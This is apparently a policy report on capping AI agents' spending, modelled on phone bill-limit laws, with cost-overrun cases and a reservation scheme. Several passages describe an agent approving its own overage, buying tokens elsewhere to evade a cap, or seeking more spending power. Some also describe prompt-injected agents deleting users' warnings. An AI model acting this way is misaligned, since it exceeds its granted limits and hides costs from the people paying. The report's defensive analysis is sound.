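Fewer and better-timed messages would help. The staged percentage warnings could apply to the month's total, while a single task could trigger a message only when it was likely to exceed its budget or cost much more than expected. The range option in Regulation E works on the same principle. A daily summary could list everything else, but it should not replace the warnings, because the banks' annual summaries achieved little. It would also make sense for the app that controls the agent to include outside services' charges in its total where it can see them, because several partial totals are easy to ignore.

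### Alerts that only the agent reads

An alert sent on time can still fail to reach a person. Many paid services report usage in the data they return to the program that called them, so when an agent makes the call, the agent receives the report instead of the user. The user may also miss an email if they have asked the agent to sort their inbox. The agent could file the warning as routine, or an attacker who had taken over the agent through prompt injection could tell it to delete the message.

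Notifying the agent can still help, since an agent that knows it is close to its budget can save its work or switch to a cheaper model. But it may also ignore the notice. Ordinary software should therefore track the spending and trigger the alert, and a notice to the agent should not count as notice to the user.

A rule could require the firm to alert the account holder through a channel that the agent cannot read, delete or answer. The British order lets banks use either a text message or a notification in the banking app. The app is probably better for warnings about an agent's spending, because some agents can read the user's texts. Permission to continue should require something only the person can provide, such as a fingerprint or a passcode that the agent does not have. Otherwise an agent with access to the user's phone could receive the warning and approve its own extra spending.

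## Setting a hard cap and deciding who may lift it

A hard cap stops spending at a set amount unless someone entitled to lift it does so. The EU, Canada and the UK have all made phone companies provide caps, but their laws differ on whether customers get one automatically, which charges count towards it and whose agreement lifts it. This last difference matters most for AI agents, because an agent that can lift its own cap can keep spending past it.

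### Three laws on phone caps

The EU's current rules, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/612* (2022), took effect on July 1, 2022. Carriers must give customers a monthly limit on charges for mobile data abroad, and the default limit must be close to, but no more than, €50 before VAT. ANCOM, the Romanian telecoms regulator, explains that after warning the customer at 80% of the limit (€40 by default), the carrier sends a second message when the customer is about to exceed it. The carrier needs the customer's express agreement to continue. According to EUR-Lex's *Roaming charges within the European Union*, the EU still bans roaming surcharges within its borders. The cut-off therefore matters mainly on trips outside the EU, where it generally also applies.

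Canada's telecoms regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission, also capped charges for domestic data. Its Wireless Code (CRTC, 2013) requires carriers to suspend charges for extra data once they reach C$50 in a monthly billing cycle, and data roaming charges once they reach C$100. Both caps are free and on by default, and the customer can explicitly agree to pay more.

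The amounts were a compromise. Consumer groups had asked for a single C$50 cap across the whole bill, which each customer could adjust. The carriers wanted no cap or, if there had to be one, a higher cap that covered only data and applied only to customers who asked for it. The CRTC left out calls and texts because it thought people understood what those cost. It set the same amounts for every customer because the carriers said that individual limits would strain their billing systems.

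Canada's code, unlike the American carriers' code, began with a cut-off and did not require usage alerts. The CRTC reasoned that an alert might not arrive, might be several hours out of date and would help only if the customer acted on it. The caps took effect on December 2, 2013, except for SaskTel, which the CRTC's *Wireless Code* (2013) gave until the following June. The CRTC's *Enhancing customer notifications* (2026) will also require carriers, from April 13, 2027, to alert customers when they reach C$50 in data roaming charges, half the cap.

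The UK requires mobile companies to offer a bill limit but lets customers decide whether to set one. Section 124S of the *Communications Act 2003*, added by the Digital Economy Act 2017, came into force on October 1, 2018. It bars a mobile company from signing a contract until the customer has had the chance to set a limit on each bill. The customer can also set, change or remove the limit later on reasonable notice. The company must warn the customer when the bill is likely to reach the limit, and again when it does.

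Parker (2017), in *Mobile bill limits implementation*, told companies how Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, understood the law. A company may offer a menu of limits if the range is wide and includes £0, which allows no spending beyond the subscription price. The law covers businesses as well as individuals. Roaming counts towards the limit, but third-party services do not. If a foreign network reports usage late and the customer exceeds the limit, the company has to absorb the cost.

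| | EU | Canada | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default or offer | On by default | On by default | Customer chooses |
| Monthly amount | About €50 before VAT | C$50 for extra data, C$100 for data roaming | Set by the customer, from £0 upwards |
| What it covers | Data while roaming | Data at home and while roaming | Calls, texts and data, at home and while roaming |
| What lifts it | Customer's express agreement | Express consent of the account holder or a user the holder has authorised | Customer's agreement after a notice |

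### Default caps and optional caps

Unlike a default cap, an optional cap protects only people who think about it. There appears to be no public figure for how many British customers have set a limit. The number may be low, since few British bank customers signed up for alerts on their own. Mobile companies at least have to offer a limit before the customer signs, which should work better than a setting in a menu. But people choosing a phone contract may not be thinking about extra charges, and customers already under contract in 2018 had no right to the offer until they renewed.

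In other respects the British limit is stronger than the Canadian one, because it covers calls and texts as well as data and lets customers choose the amount. A rule for AI agents could combine the two by requiring a default cap that the account holder can change. The Canadian carriers' objection about billing systems is weaker now that British law gives each customer a choice of limit, and an AI company or app should have little trouble storing a different figure for each account.

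Canadian surveys don't show how much of the improvement there is due to the caps. In a fall 2016 survey, 21% of Canadians reported bill shock, and 48% of those blamed data overage charges, which is about 10% of all respondents. In a late 2025 survey by CRTC (2026), the figures were 17% and 12%, or about 2% of all respondents. The caps were C$50 and C$100 throughout, so they cannot by themselves explain the fall. Bigger data allowances probably explain much of it. By late 2025, about 86% of people with data plans had paid no overage charges for a year. Few customers now reach the cap, so it is useful for limiting the rare large bill.

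The default cap on an agent's spending should depend on how the customer pays. If the customer pays a flat monthly fee, the natural default is no extra charges, like the British £0 limit. At least one Canadian brand, Koodo, asked for consent before charging anything extra, although the law let it charge C$50 first. A customer who pays for every token needs a default above zero. The CRTC chose its figures from average bills and prices for extra data. A regulator could do the same for AI services if it revisited the figure as prices changed.

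The EU lets carriers set a limit in megabytes if they tell customers beforehand what that volume will cost. Most people don't know what five million tokens cost, so an AI company that sets limits in tokens should also have to state the limit in money.

### Canada's dispute over shared plans

On a shared plan, one account holder pays for several people's phones. The 2013 code required "the customer" to agree to charges beyond the cap but didn't say which of these people was the customer. Some carriers sent the request to the phone that had used the data and accepted an answer from whoever was holding it. Mondaq's *CRTC bans cellphone unlocking fees new devices to be unlocked* describes a Bell customer who received a bill of more than C$1,700 for one month. Her son, a minor on her family plan, had reached his data limit and could get more just by answering "Yes" to a text.

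Who may agree to extra charges on a shared plan was among the most contentious issues in the CRTC's *Review of the Wireless Code* (2017). The body that handles telecoms complaints had heard from many account holders who said they had never agreed to the charges, and it already interpreted the code to mean that only the account holder could agree. Consumer groups supported this reading. Bell, Rogers, Telus and the industry association opposed it, arguing that anyone who signs up for a shared plan implicitly accepts responsibility for what the other users do, including children. They also said that small businesses needed employees to be able to approve extra data.

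The CRTC decided that, by default, only the account holder may agree to go over the cap. The account holder can authorise other users to agree as well, and can withdraw that permission later. If there is a complaint, the carrier has to prove that the account holder gave the authorisation knowingly and expressly. Employers who want employees to approve extra data can authorise them, which addresses the small-business argument. Several carriers already let account holders block other users from approving charges, so the main change was that parents no longer had to find the setting and turn the permission off.

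The parties also disagreed about whether each phone had its own cap. Some carriers multiplied the cap by the number of devices, so a plan with five phones could run up C$250 in extra data and C$500 in roaming charges before reaching the caps. Telus objected that a small business might reach a single cap too quickly. The CRTC ruled that the cap applied to the whole account, because multiplying it greatly weakened the protection.

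It also stopped carriers from avoiding the cap by relabelling charges. The price of a one-time data package now counts towards the C$50, as do the higher tiers of "flex" plans, whose monthly fee rises with use. Plans sold as prepaid count as ordinary billed plans if the carrier can charge more after the balance runs out. But customers kept complaining about bills above C$100 from daily-fee roaming packages, and the CRTC had to repeat in 2026 that the roaming cap includes those fees.

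These rulings carry over well to AI services. If an agent splits a job among five others, one cap should cover them all. If an app sells "boosts" or extra credits to customers who have reached their limit, the price should count towards the cap on extra charges.

### Whether an agent may approve its own overage

An AI agent is much like the son in the Bell case: it uses the service and tries to finish its task while somebody else pays. The equivalent of the carriers' argument is that anyone who connects an agent to an account has implicitly agreed to whatever it spends. The Canadian answer to both arguments is that use of an account does not include the power to lift its cap.

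Read literally, the Canadian code would not let the account holder authorise the agent either, because it defines a device user as "a person who uses a device". The British law is less clear, because it requires the customer to agree, and a company could argue that an agent acting on the customer's instructions agrees on the customer's behalf. Any new law should explicitly rule out agreement by an agent.

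Banning agents from raising their own spending caps inconveniences users very little, and it makes them choose the real limit themselves. If an agent can raise a $50 cap to $100 without asking, the user effectively has a $100 cap, and if it can raise the cap by any amount, the user has no cap. People do use agents to avoid being interrupted, and someone who starts a long job at night might rather pay another $20 than wake up to a paused task. But that person can get the same result by setting a higher cap beforehand.

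The ban can still let an agent divide up a budget. If a person allows $20 for a task, the main agent can give $5 each to four others and move unspent money among them, as long as the total does not exceed $20. Any agent should also be free to lower a limit or stop spending. A second agent could usefully review the first one's requests and refuse some of them, but it should not be able to grant any, because planted text might mislead it too.

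If a teenager tells the family's agent to keep spending past the cap, the instruction comes from a person, but not from the account holder. The request should go to the account holder or to an adult the account holder has authorised.

### What counts as express consent

The British law has the most useful rules on timing. A customer can agree to exceed the limit only after the company has notified them that the bill is likely to reach it or has reached it, and the company must confirm the agreement in writing. If the company keeps supplying the service past the limit, the customer's continued use does not count as agreement. This last rule matters even more for agents, which keep working until something stops them.

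Canada adds rules against hidden or bundled consent. Some carriers had asked customers to buy a data package and lift the cap in a single transaction. The CRTC ruled that lifting the cap needs separate consent once charges reach C$50. The regulator does not accept a default setting or a failure to opt out as express consent, and carriers may not make customers waive their rights under the code to get service. Under these principles, an AI company could not use its terms of use to let the agent approve further charges.

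Neither Canada nor the UK requires customers to set a new limit when they consent to further charges. Consent lasts for the rest of the monthly billing cycle in Canada and covers the billing period in the UK. A phone customer's charges over those weeks are limited by how much data one person uses, but an agent that spends $30 an hour without stopping would spend $20,160 if four weeks remained. Consent to an agent's overage should therefore specify an amount and an end date, and apply to one task unless the account holder chooses otherwise.

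Lifting a cap should also need the same proof as answering an alert, such as a fingerprint. Rogers' *The Wireless Code* tells customers that the account holder and authorised users can agree by replying to the text about the cap, but an agent with access to the user's texts could reply too. As in Canada, the firm should have to show that the right person agreed.

A request to raise the cap should also include the information the person needs to decide: what the task has cost so far, how much of it is done, what the rest will probably cost and what will happen if they refuse. Agents predict their own costs badly, so the request should present the estimate as uncertain and the new limit as firm.

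### When a cap interrupts a task

In 2013, carriers mainly objected that a cap could cut off a service that customers wanted to keep. The CRTC replied that its rule suspends the charges and does not require carriers to suspend the service. Customers who regularly use more can buy a larger package or expressly opt out of the cap. In practice, carriers that charge for extra data suspend data at the cap and text the customer for consent before restoring it. Freedom Mobile, which doesn't charge for extra data, slows the connection instead. Calls and texts continue because the caps cover only data. The British limit covers calls, so the law preserves the companies' duty to connect emergency calls.

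The objection is stronger for agents, because a phone customer whose data is cut off halfway through a video can watch the rest later, while an agent that stops partway through a job may leave a half-edited document, a half-booked trip or an unfinished form that is due at midnight. If the app has not saved the work, the user has paid for nothing and may have to pay again.

Firms can avoid most of this harm without giving up the cap. The app can save the work and pause at the cap, as it would after an alert. Saving costs a little money, so the app should reserve part of the budget for it. In the earlier 100-round example, rereading the record once to write a closing summary would cost $2, and a 2,000-token summary would add 10 cents. A $5 reserve would cover both and leave some money for shutting down a rented computer. The reserve should come out of the cap. If a firm instead adds a $5 "grace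 amount" on top of a $50 cap, the cap is really $55, and the firm should say so.

A reserve does not help with a half-booked trip. The agent should price the whole trip before it buys any part of it. If the total would exceed the budget, it should ask the user before booking anything. Fares can still change between bookings, so it also makes sense to start with the part that the user can cancel.

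Some services are too important to stop. The emergency-call rule is a good model because it protects one function and keeps the limit on everything else. For example, a user might set aside $40 a month that an agent could spend only on reordering medicine. The user should decide which tasks are essential, because a firm might exempt too many.

Firms can also continue the service at their own expense. An AI company could finish a nearly complete task for free or switch to a cheaper model, much as Freedom Mobile slows its customers' connections. This works for tokens, which the company supplies itself, but a hotel or an outside search service will still charge.

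Stopping will still sometimes cost more than continuing. A missed tax deadline, for example, could bring a penalty larger than any likely overage. The user can approve a higher limit for such a task at the start. If the user forgets, the cap will do some harm. But a user who knows the deadline can plan for it, whereas without a cap, even a task that seemed trivial can lead to an unlimited bill.

### A monthly cap, a task cap and a one-time raise

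With only a monthly cap, one runaway task on the first day can use up the whole month's money. A cap on each task prevents that and lets the user find out sooner that something is wrong. If both caps apply, the agent must stop at whichever it reaches first.

Suppose a user has a monthly cap of $60 for tokens and paid tools, and a standard cap of $15 per task. Card purchases have separate limits. The user asks an agent to sort and label several thousand family photographs, having spent $38 so far this month. That leaves $22 for the month, so the $15 task cap is the tighter limit. The app holds back $1.50 of the $15 for saving the work.

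| Moment | Spent on task | Spent this month | Task cap | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task starts | $0 | $38.00 | $15 | $60 |
| App stops new work | $13.50 | $51.50 | $15 | $60 |
| Agent has saved its work | $14.20 | $52.20 | $15 | $60 |
| User approves a raise | $14.20 | $52.20 | $25 | $63 |
| Task finishes | $22.80 | $60.80 | $25 | $63 |
| Raise ends | $22.80 | $60.80 | $15 | $60 |

When the agent pauses, it has labelled about 60% of the photographs. The app tells the user that the rest will probably cost $9 and asks to raise the task cap to $25, to leave some margin. That would allow another $10.80 of spending and could take the month's total to $63, so the request has to cover both caps. If it covered only the task cap, the agent would stop again at the $60 monthly cap, with the job nearly done.

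The user approves both figures with a fingerprint, for this task only and for the next 24 hours. The agent spends another $8.60 and finishes. The caps then return to $15 and $60. Because the month's total is already $60.80, the agent can't start another paid task until the new month begins or the user approves another increase. If the user had refused or not answered, the bill would have stayed at $52.20 and the user would have kept the labels already made.

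If the user's "yes" had lifted the caps without setting new ones, an agent that kept relabelling the same photographs overnight could have run up the $240 bill from the earlier example. With the one-time raise, the user could lose at most $10.80 after saying yes, provided that the software stopped the agent on time.

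## Making a cap hold when software does the spending

In the photograph example, the app stopped the agent before it reached the cap, but many caps act too late and the bill exceeds the user's limit. This excess, called the overshoot, depends mainly on how fast the agent spends and how quickly the firm reacts, so a designer can work out the worst case in advance.

### Why caps leak

Nobody knows the exact price of a call to an AI model until the call ends, because the price depends on how much the model writes. If an agent has $1 left under its cap and makes a call that costs $3, the bill exceeds the cap by $2 even if the firm's records are up to date.

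Spending records usually lag behind use because charges take time to add up, and the service keeps accepting requests until the new total arrives. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, put the delay for Google's Gemini models at about ten minutes. According to *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs on Google Cloud typically appear within a day but sometimes take longer, so Google Cloud's caps mostly rely on faster estimates based on list prices.

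Agents that work side by side can also exceed a shared cap. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, gave three agents a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. In all 30 trials, each agent checked the total, saw that there was room and made a call that cost 23 units, so together they spent 69. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the mistake arises but give little evidence of how common it is.

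A spending cap can also miss charges that are metered separately. *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, reports that a cap missed €290 of search charges that came with €10 of model use.

### How large the overshoot can be

After spending passes the cap, new calls keep starting until the firm blocks them, and the calls then in progress usually run to the end. This gives an upper limit:

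overshoot ≤ (highest spending rate × delay) + cost of calls still running

Suppose 20 agents share a job, each makes two calls a minute, and each call costs $0.70. They spend $28 a minute, so a ten-minute delay in blocking them adds $280 to the bill. If all 20 have a call in progress when the block takes effect, those calls add another $14, bringing the total to $294.

The table shows the first part of the formula, without the calls still running.

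| Delay | $0.50 a minute | $28 a minute | $150 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $0.50 | $28 | $150 |
| 10 minutes | $5 | $280 | $1,500 |
| 24 hours | $720 | $40,320 | $216,000 |

The lowest rate comes from the $30-an-hour agent in the earlier examples. The other two are high but realistic. Tom's Hardware reports that a thief with a stolen Gemini key ran up $82,314 in 48 hours, or about $29 a minute. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a user's post, reports that a stranger spent about $6,000 in roughly 40 minutes on a project that had been idle for five months. Google's systems suspended the project shortly afterwards.

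The overshoot does not depend on the size of the cap. An overshoot of $294 is 6% of a $5,000 budget, but it turns a $50 budget into a bill of $344. A delay that a business barely notices can make a cap nearly useless to a consumer.

A firm that cannot shorten the delay can lower the spending rate. To keep the overshoot within about $5 with a ten-minute delay, it would have to limit the account to 50 cents a minute. AI companies already limit how fast customers use tokens, but at levels that suit businesses. The lowest standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's *Rate limits* allow 2 million new input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. At GPT-6 Astra's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, using that many would cost $40 a minute.

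The firm can also stop the spending early. Google Cloud advises customers to set a cap slightly below their real limit. A tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sends an email at 80% of the budget and starts shutting things down at 90%. On a $50 budget, that leaves $5, which covers a ten-minute delay at 50 cents a minute but only 11 seconds at $28 a minute.

### What users report

Some overruns look too large for a ten-minute delay to explain. The forum accounts that follow are users' own reports. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, David describes a Gemini project with a monthly limit of €600 that reached €1,006.55 after misuse on May 30 and 31, 2026. The spike on those two days came to €409.29, so the project had probably spent about €597 beforehand, and nearly all of the spike was over the limit. A ten-minute delay would explain this only if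 the misuse cost about €40 a minute. David asked Google to refund or credit everything above €600.

In another case, the user's own agent ran up the bill. The 2026 post *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed* describes giving a Gemini research agent a document of about 65,000 tokens and setting a cap of €8. The agent returned an error, but according to the user it kept running for 92 hours and read more than 26 million tokens. Four days later, when €138 was overdue, Google notified the user that the cap had paused the service.

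This agent spent only about €1.50 an hour, so a ten-minute delay would have cost 25 cents. But the charges seem to have counted toward the cap only after the job ended, so the delay lasted as long as the job. Google's *Billing* warns that agent sessions and other long-running tasks may go past a project's cap. That exception is serious because people use agents for long-running tasks. The user says that support refunded part of the bill, refused to waive the last €18 or so, and called API management "a shared responsibility". According to Tom's Hardware, Google's first reply to the company with the $82,314 bill was similar.

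Neither a small budget nor prepayment reliably prevented large bills. Morales reports on a customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap who received an $18,000 bill after an attacker made 60,000 requests with a forgotten public key. In *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*, an OpenAI customer quotes a support reply that prepaid credits "do not always function as an immediate hard stop". Deleting a key may not stop charges immediately either. PPC Land mentions a developer whose charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes after all the keys had been deleted, though some of these may have been earlier charges arriving late.

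Stolen keys caused several of these bills, but an agent can do as much damage without an attacker. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent repeatedly tried to correct a corrupted entry, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. At that rate, a ten-minute delay in stopping it would cost more than $8,000.

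Khan found many smaller cases in the public bug reports of 21 projects, mostly software for building agents. The reports contained 63 confirmed overruns, the worst of which cost one user about $2,150. Khan's catalogue has 110 entries, counting requests for missing budget features and similar reports. The largest group, 27 entries, involves agents that kept retrying. Developers often fixed a bug within a day or two of the report, but by then at least one user had paid. Khan was looking for such failures, so the catalogue is not evidence of how common they are.

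### The cost of a task and the cost of a call

A firm might try to prevent overshoot by predicting what a task will cost, but this is hard when runs of the same task differ as much as Bai and colleagues found. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar spread in an experiment where agents did 27 coding tasks ten times each on a tidier and a messier version of the code. Token use varied so much between runs that a difference of about 10% between the versions on a single task could have been chance.

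Clearer instructions make a task cheaper but do not make its cost more predictable. In Smékal's experiment, cutting a full task description down to a plain statement of the problem raised token use by 29.7%, but changing the instructions did not change how much the cost varied between runs.

Costs are also least predictable on the tasks where the user is likely to get the least for the money. Bai and colleagues found that costs varied most from run to run on the most expensive problems. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems they all failed than on the 230 they all solved, probably because they could not reliably detect which problems they could not solve.

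Agents are not good at tracking their own remaining budget either. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading agents could estimate at each step how much more they would need, and warn when they were unlikely to finish. More capable agents were not much better at this (the correlation was about 0.35), although training can improve it.

Enforcing a cap requires only the highest possible price of the next call, not a forecast for the whole task. Ordinary software can usually calculate that price before the call starts.

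### Reserving money before each call

The calculation works because an app can count the tokens it is about to send and limit how many the model writes back.

1. Before each call, the app works out the worst-case price, which is the input tokens at the input price plus the maximum output at the output price.
2. It adds this to the money already spent and the money reserved for other running calls. If the sum would pass the cap, the app refuses the call. Otherwise it reserves the worst-case price.
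3. When the call ends, the app replaces the reservation with the real price, which frees the difference for other calls.

Suppose each $0.70 call in the earlier example uses 60,000 input tokens, costing $0.60, and 2,000 output tokens, costing $0.10. If the app allows up to 18,000 output tokens per call, a call could cost up to $1.50. Now suppose the cap is $50, the agents have spent $44, and all 20 are about to make a call.

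| Moment | Spent | Free to reserve | What the app does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $44.00 | $6.00 | Allows four calls and makes 16 wait |
| Four calls end | $46.80 | $3.20 | Allows two calls |
| Two calls end | $48.20 | $1.80 | Allows one call |
| One call ends | $48.90 | $1.10 | Refuses further calls |

Without reservations, each agent would compare the $44 total with the $50 cap and go ahead. The 20 calls would cost $14 and take the total to $58, even if the firm updated it instantly.

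The app has to do the check and the reservation in a single step so that no other call can come between them. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a check, which holds no money, from a reservation, which does. In this design, the software frees the reservation only if it can confirm that the call never started. If a connection fails and it is unclear whether the call went through, the software counts the maximum as spent unless it has a better measurement.

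Khan compared a program that reserves money with five common ways of limiting an agent. Three of them limited the number of steps, and two checked spending only after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while the reservation program never did. It also stayed within the cap in 160 other runs that varied more. Khan wrote the reservation program and tested it on very small budgets, so a larger independent test would be useful. But the method is simple, and for a single agent a four-line counter that made the same estimates worked just as well.

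### What reservations cost in unused budget

Reservations leave some of the budget unspent. When the app refuses the last call, the unused amount is less than the worst-case price of that call, $1.50 in the example. That is 3% of a $50 cap but 30% of a $5 cap. A very small cap may not allow any calls.

Crude estimates can leave much more of the budget unused. Khan's default method estimated the number of tokens from the length of the text, doubled that estimate for safety, and typically reserved four to six times the real cost. In one test with a 5-cent cap, the program allowed 22 of 40 tasks and spent 4.04 cents. Each reservation was about one cent, so the program stopped with just under a cent left, or 19% of the budget. Without a cap, the 40 tasks would have cost about 7.3 cents.

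More accurate counting reduces the waste. When Khan's program asked the AI company for an exact token count, the reservations were close to the real cost, but each request took another 0.9 to 1.7 seconds. Over 100 rounds, that adds one and a half to three minutes, which would hardly matter for an overnight job.

Long tasks leave more money unused because the agent rereads a growing record. In the earlier 100-round example, rereading the record in the last round costs $2 at full price but 20 cents with a discount for repeated text. Unless the app is sure of the discount, it has to reserve the full $2. Near the end of the budget, the app can lower the maximum output so that another call fits. In the example with $1.10 left, a limit of 10,000 output tokens would bring the worst case down to $1.10. If that limit is too low, the model stops partway through its answer, and the user still pays for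 the partial answer.

Dividing a budget among several agents can waste even more of it. Khan also tried two safe versions of the three-agent experiment, in which each call had to reserve 31 units. One of the three calls could run when the agents reserved from a shared budget of 60 units, but none could when each agent had its own 20. A shared budget is therefore usually better for small tasks, as long as one program tracks the total.

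### What a reservation can miss

The worst-case price is reliable only if the limit on output covers everything the AI company charges for. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, which the user pays for but does not see. Khan warns that the ordinary output limit does not always cover this text, so the app may reserve too little money. The AI company can solve this by offering one limit that includes the hidden text.

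Paid searches need a limit too, since a model may run several in one call. At OpenAI's listed price of one cent per search, a maximum of 20 searches would add 20 cents to the reservation. For a rented computer billed by time, the app would have to reserve the price of each new session before starting it, and shut the computer down if the remaining budget could not cover that price.

An app's reservations also don't stop a thief who uses the API key from another program. Only the company that accepts the key can refuse those calls, so AI companies should apply the cap themselves. They already have part of the technology. Anthropic, for example, enforces its limits on tokens per minute by estimating the input at the start of each request, correcting the estimate during the request, and counting the output as the model produces it. To enforce a money cap, a company would multiply these counts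 by the price, but it would also have to combine the figures from all its servers quickly.

No AI company can see what an agent spends with other firms, but the user can get around this by dividing the total beforehand. In the earlier $300 weekend, the user could allow $20 for tokens, $15 for the mapping service and $265 for card purchases. If each firm held to its own cap, the weekend could not cost more than $300, even if the firms exchanged no information. The drawback, which Khan also found with divided budgets, is that the agent could not book the $280 hotel even if it had spent only a few dollars on tokens.

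### What AI companies and cloud firms now offer

All of the large providers described here let customers set monthly caps that stop use, although most of these controls are for developers' accounts. Google added caps on Gemini projects in March 2026 and released broader Google Cloud caps in public preview on July 28. The preview covers the Gemini models, Google's platform for building agents and two services for running programs. Nambi (2026) says in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that the Google Cloud caps take effect within minutes. OpenAI's *Spend limits* lists both alerts and hard limits.

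| Provider | What the customer can cap each month | What may still be added to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini projects | One project | About ten minutes of use, and long-running tasks |
| Google Cloud | One service within one project | Requests in progress, late-reported use, storage and other fixed charges |
| OpenAI | The whole account, a project or an API key | A small amount of use while the block takes effect |
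| Anthropic | The whole account or a section of it | *Rate limits* gives no figure |

AWS announced its version of a spending cap in September 2026, and it is available to a limited number of customers. A project that reaches its limit pauses for the rest of the month. AWS can also block new resources as a project approaches its limit, which reduces overspending.

Customers must set most of these caps themselves, and with OpenAI they must also turn on enforcement. An earlier OpenAI customer reported in *Project limits not being respected* that they had assumed project budgets were hard limits, but a test project with a $1 budget sent a warning email and kept working. Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that hard caps should apply unless customers opt out, since most businesses would probably prefer an interrupted service to a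 surprise $10,000 bill.

The caps that apply automatically are high. Google limits a new paying Gemini account to $250 a month, and Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows $500. Google raises its limit to $2,000, without asking the customer, once the customer has paid $100 in total and three days have passed since the first payment. These limits protect the firms as well as their customers, and a consumer should not have to rely on them. A firm that raises a cap because the customer has paid before does so without the express consent that Canadian phone rules require.

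Google Cloud's cap has a similar weakness. Once a customer lifts the cap by hand, it does not stop spending again that month unless the customer sets a higher amount. A customer who needs another $10 to finish a task can therefore remove the protection for weeks with one click.

Prepaid credits are the simplest control. New Gemini customers pay in advance by default, and all their keys stop working when the balance reaches zero. The balance can still go negative if the cutoff is delayed, and Google deducts the shortfall from the next purchase. Google also lets customers limit automatic top-ups each month, which would have cut short the overnight series of 12 top-ups in the earlier example. Anthropic offers a monthly cap to subscribers who buy extra use beyond their plan, which is closer to what an ordinary consumer needs than a cap on a developer's project.

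All of these caps are monthly, so the app still has to provide the task cap. The providers also describe their delays loosely, with phrases such as "within minutes" and "slightly exceed". Google's March announcement makes users responsible for the excess, unlike Ofcom's guidance on late-reported roaming charges.

A rule could set a maximum overshoot and let each firm decide how to stay within it. If overshoot could not exceed 10% of the cap even when an account spent at its highest allowed rate, a firm with a ten-minute delay would have to limit an account with a $50 cap to about 50 cents a minute. A firm that reserved money before each call could let the same account spend much faster.

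## Limiting what an agent can do with a card or bank account

A shop sets its price before any money moves, so a merchant or card issuer can refuse an agent's purchase before the agent exceeds a spending limit. Deciding which purchases to refuse is harder. A $200 limit stops a $500 order, but it also allows a $180 order that the user didn't want. How much an agent can misspend depends on which payment credential the user gives it and what limits that credential carries.

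### Five ways to give an agent spending power

The table runs from the loosest method to the tightest.

| Method | What it prevents | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Bank login | Little beyond the bank's own transfer limits | Transfers, bill payments and new payees |
| Stored card | Transfers out of the account, and spending above the card's limit | Any purchase wherever the card works |
| Substitute card number with limits | Other merchants, larger amounts, later payments | A wrong purchase at the right shop and under the limit |
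| Signed mandate | The same, plus use by a different agent and, if the user lists items, other goods | Anything that meets the conditions the user signed |
| Approval of each payment | Any purchase the user notices and refuses | Purchases the user approves without reading |

An agent with a customer's bank login can do nearly everything the customer can do online. The bank may see only a valid password, and the customer cannot limit the agent to paying one bill. A stored card is safer, though a debit card still draws on the checking account. To stop the agent from using the card number, the customer usually has to cancel the card and update every subscription charged to it.

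An agent can pay with a substitute card number instead of the real one. Payment firms call this number a payment token, which is unrelated to the tokens that AI models read. The issuer or card network can restrict the substitute number to one merchant, a maximum amount and a set period, and can cancel it while the real card keeps working. The issuer's software enforces these limits, so an agent tricked by planted text still cannot exceed them.

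A prepaid purse is a cruder limit. Fortune (2026) describes PayBox, a product from the payments company MoonPay that lets people load money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency for their Claude or ChatGPT agent to spend. The agent can buy from any merchant set up to deal with agents. The user can lose no more than the balance, as long as the purse does not refill automatically.

Requiring the user to approve every payment is the strictest control, but it works only while the user pays attention. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that an agent that needs approval every time is "a faster checkout button". Someone who has approved 50 correct orders may also approve the wrong one by habit, much as bank customers may stop reading alerts that are mostly false alarms. It makes sense to save approval requests for purchases that are large, unusual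 or hard to reverse.

### What OpenAI and the card networks offer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains that the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute number, with its own security code and expiry date, only after this approval. Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details.

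The default limit on unattended spending is therefore zero. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the card's existing protections still cover eligible disputes. Only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with an eligible card can use the wallet. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely and set limits by amount, category or period.

The card networks expect the same shift. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa expects users to approve most purchases at first. Mastercard has announced that agents will be able to buy services for businesses, such as advertising for a coffee shop. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2026, they gave no launch date, price or design, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Visa warned on its product page that the final version might lack some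 of the features described there.

Visa's Jack Forestell imagines an agent that offers to stop checking with its user after the user has approved a thousand purchases. The wallet should make that offer instead, because the agent would be asking for more power for itself. The wallet should propose a specific limit, such as $30 a purchase at shops the user already buys from, and keep asking about all other purchases.

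An agent with a card could also get around a cap on tokens. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) suggests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could eventually buy extra model use and other services on its own, within limits the user sets. Without a rule against it, an agent that reached its $15 token cap could use the card to buy another $15 of tokens elsewhere. Such purchases should count towards the token cap, as one-time data packages count towards the phone cap in Canada.

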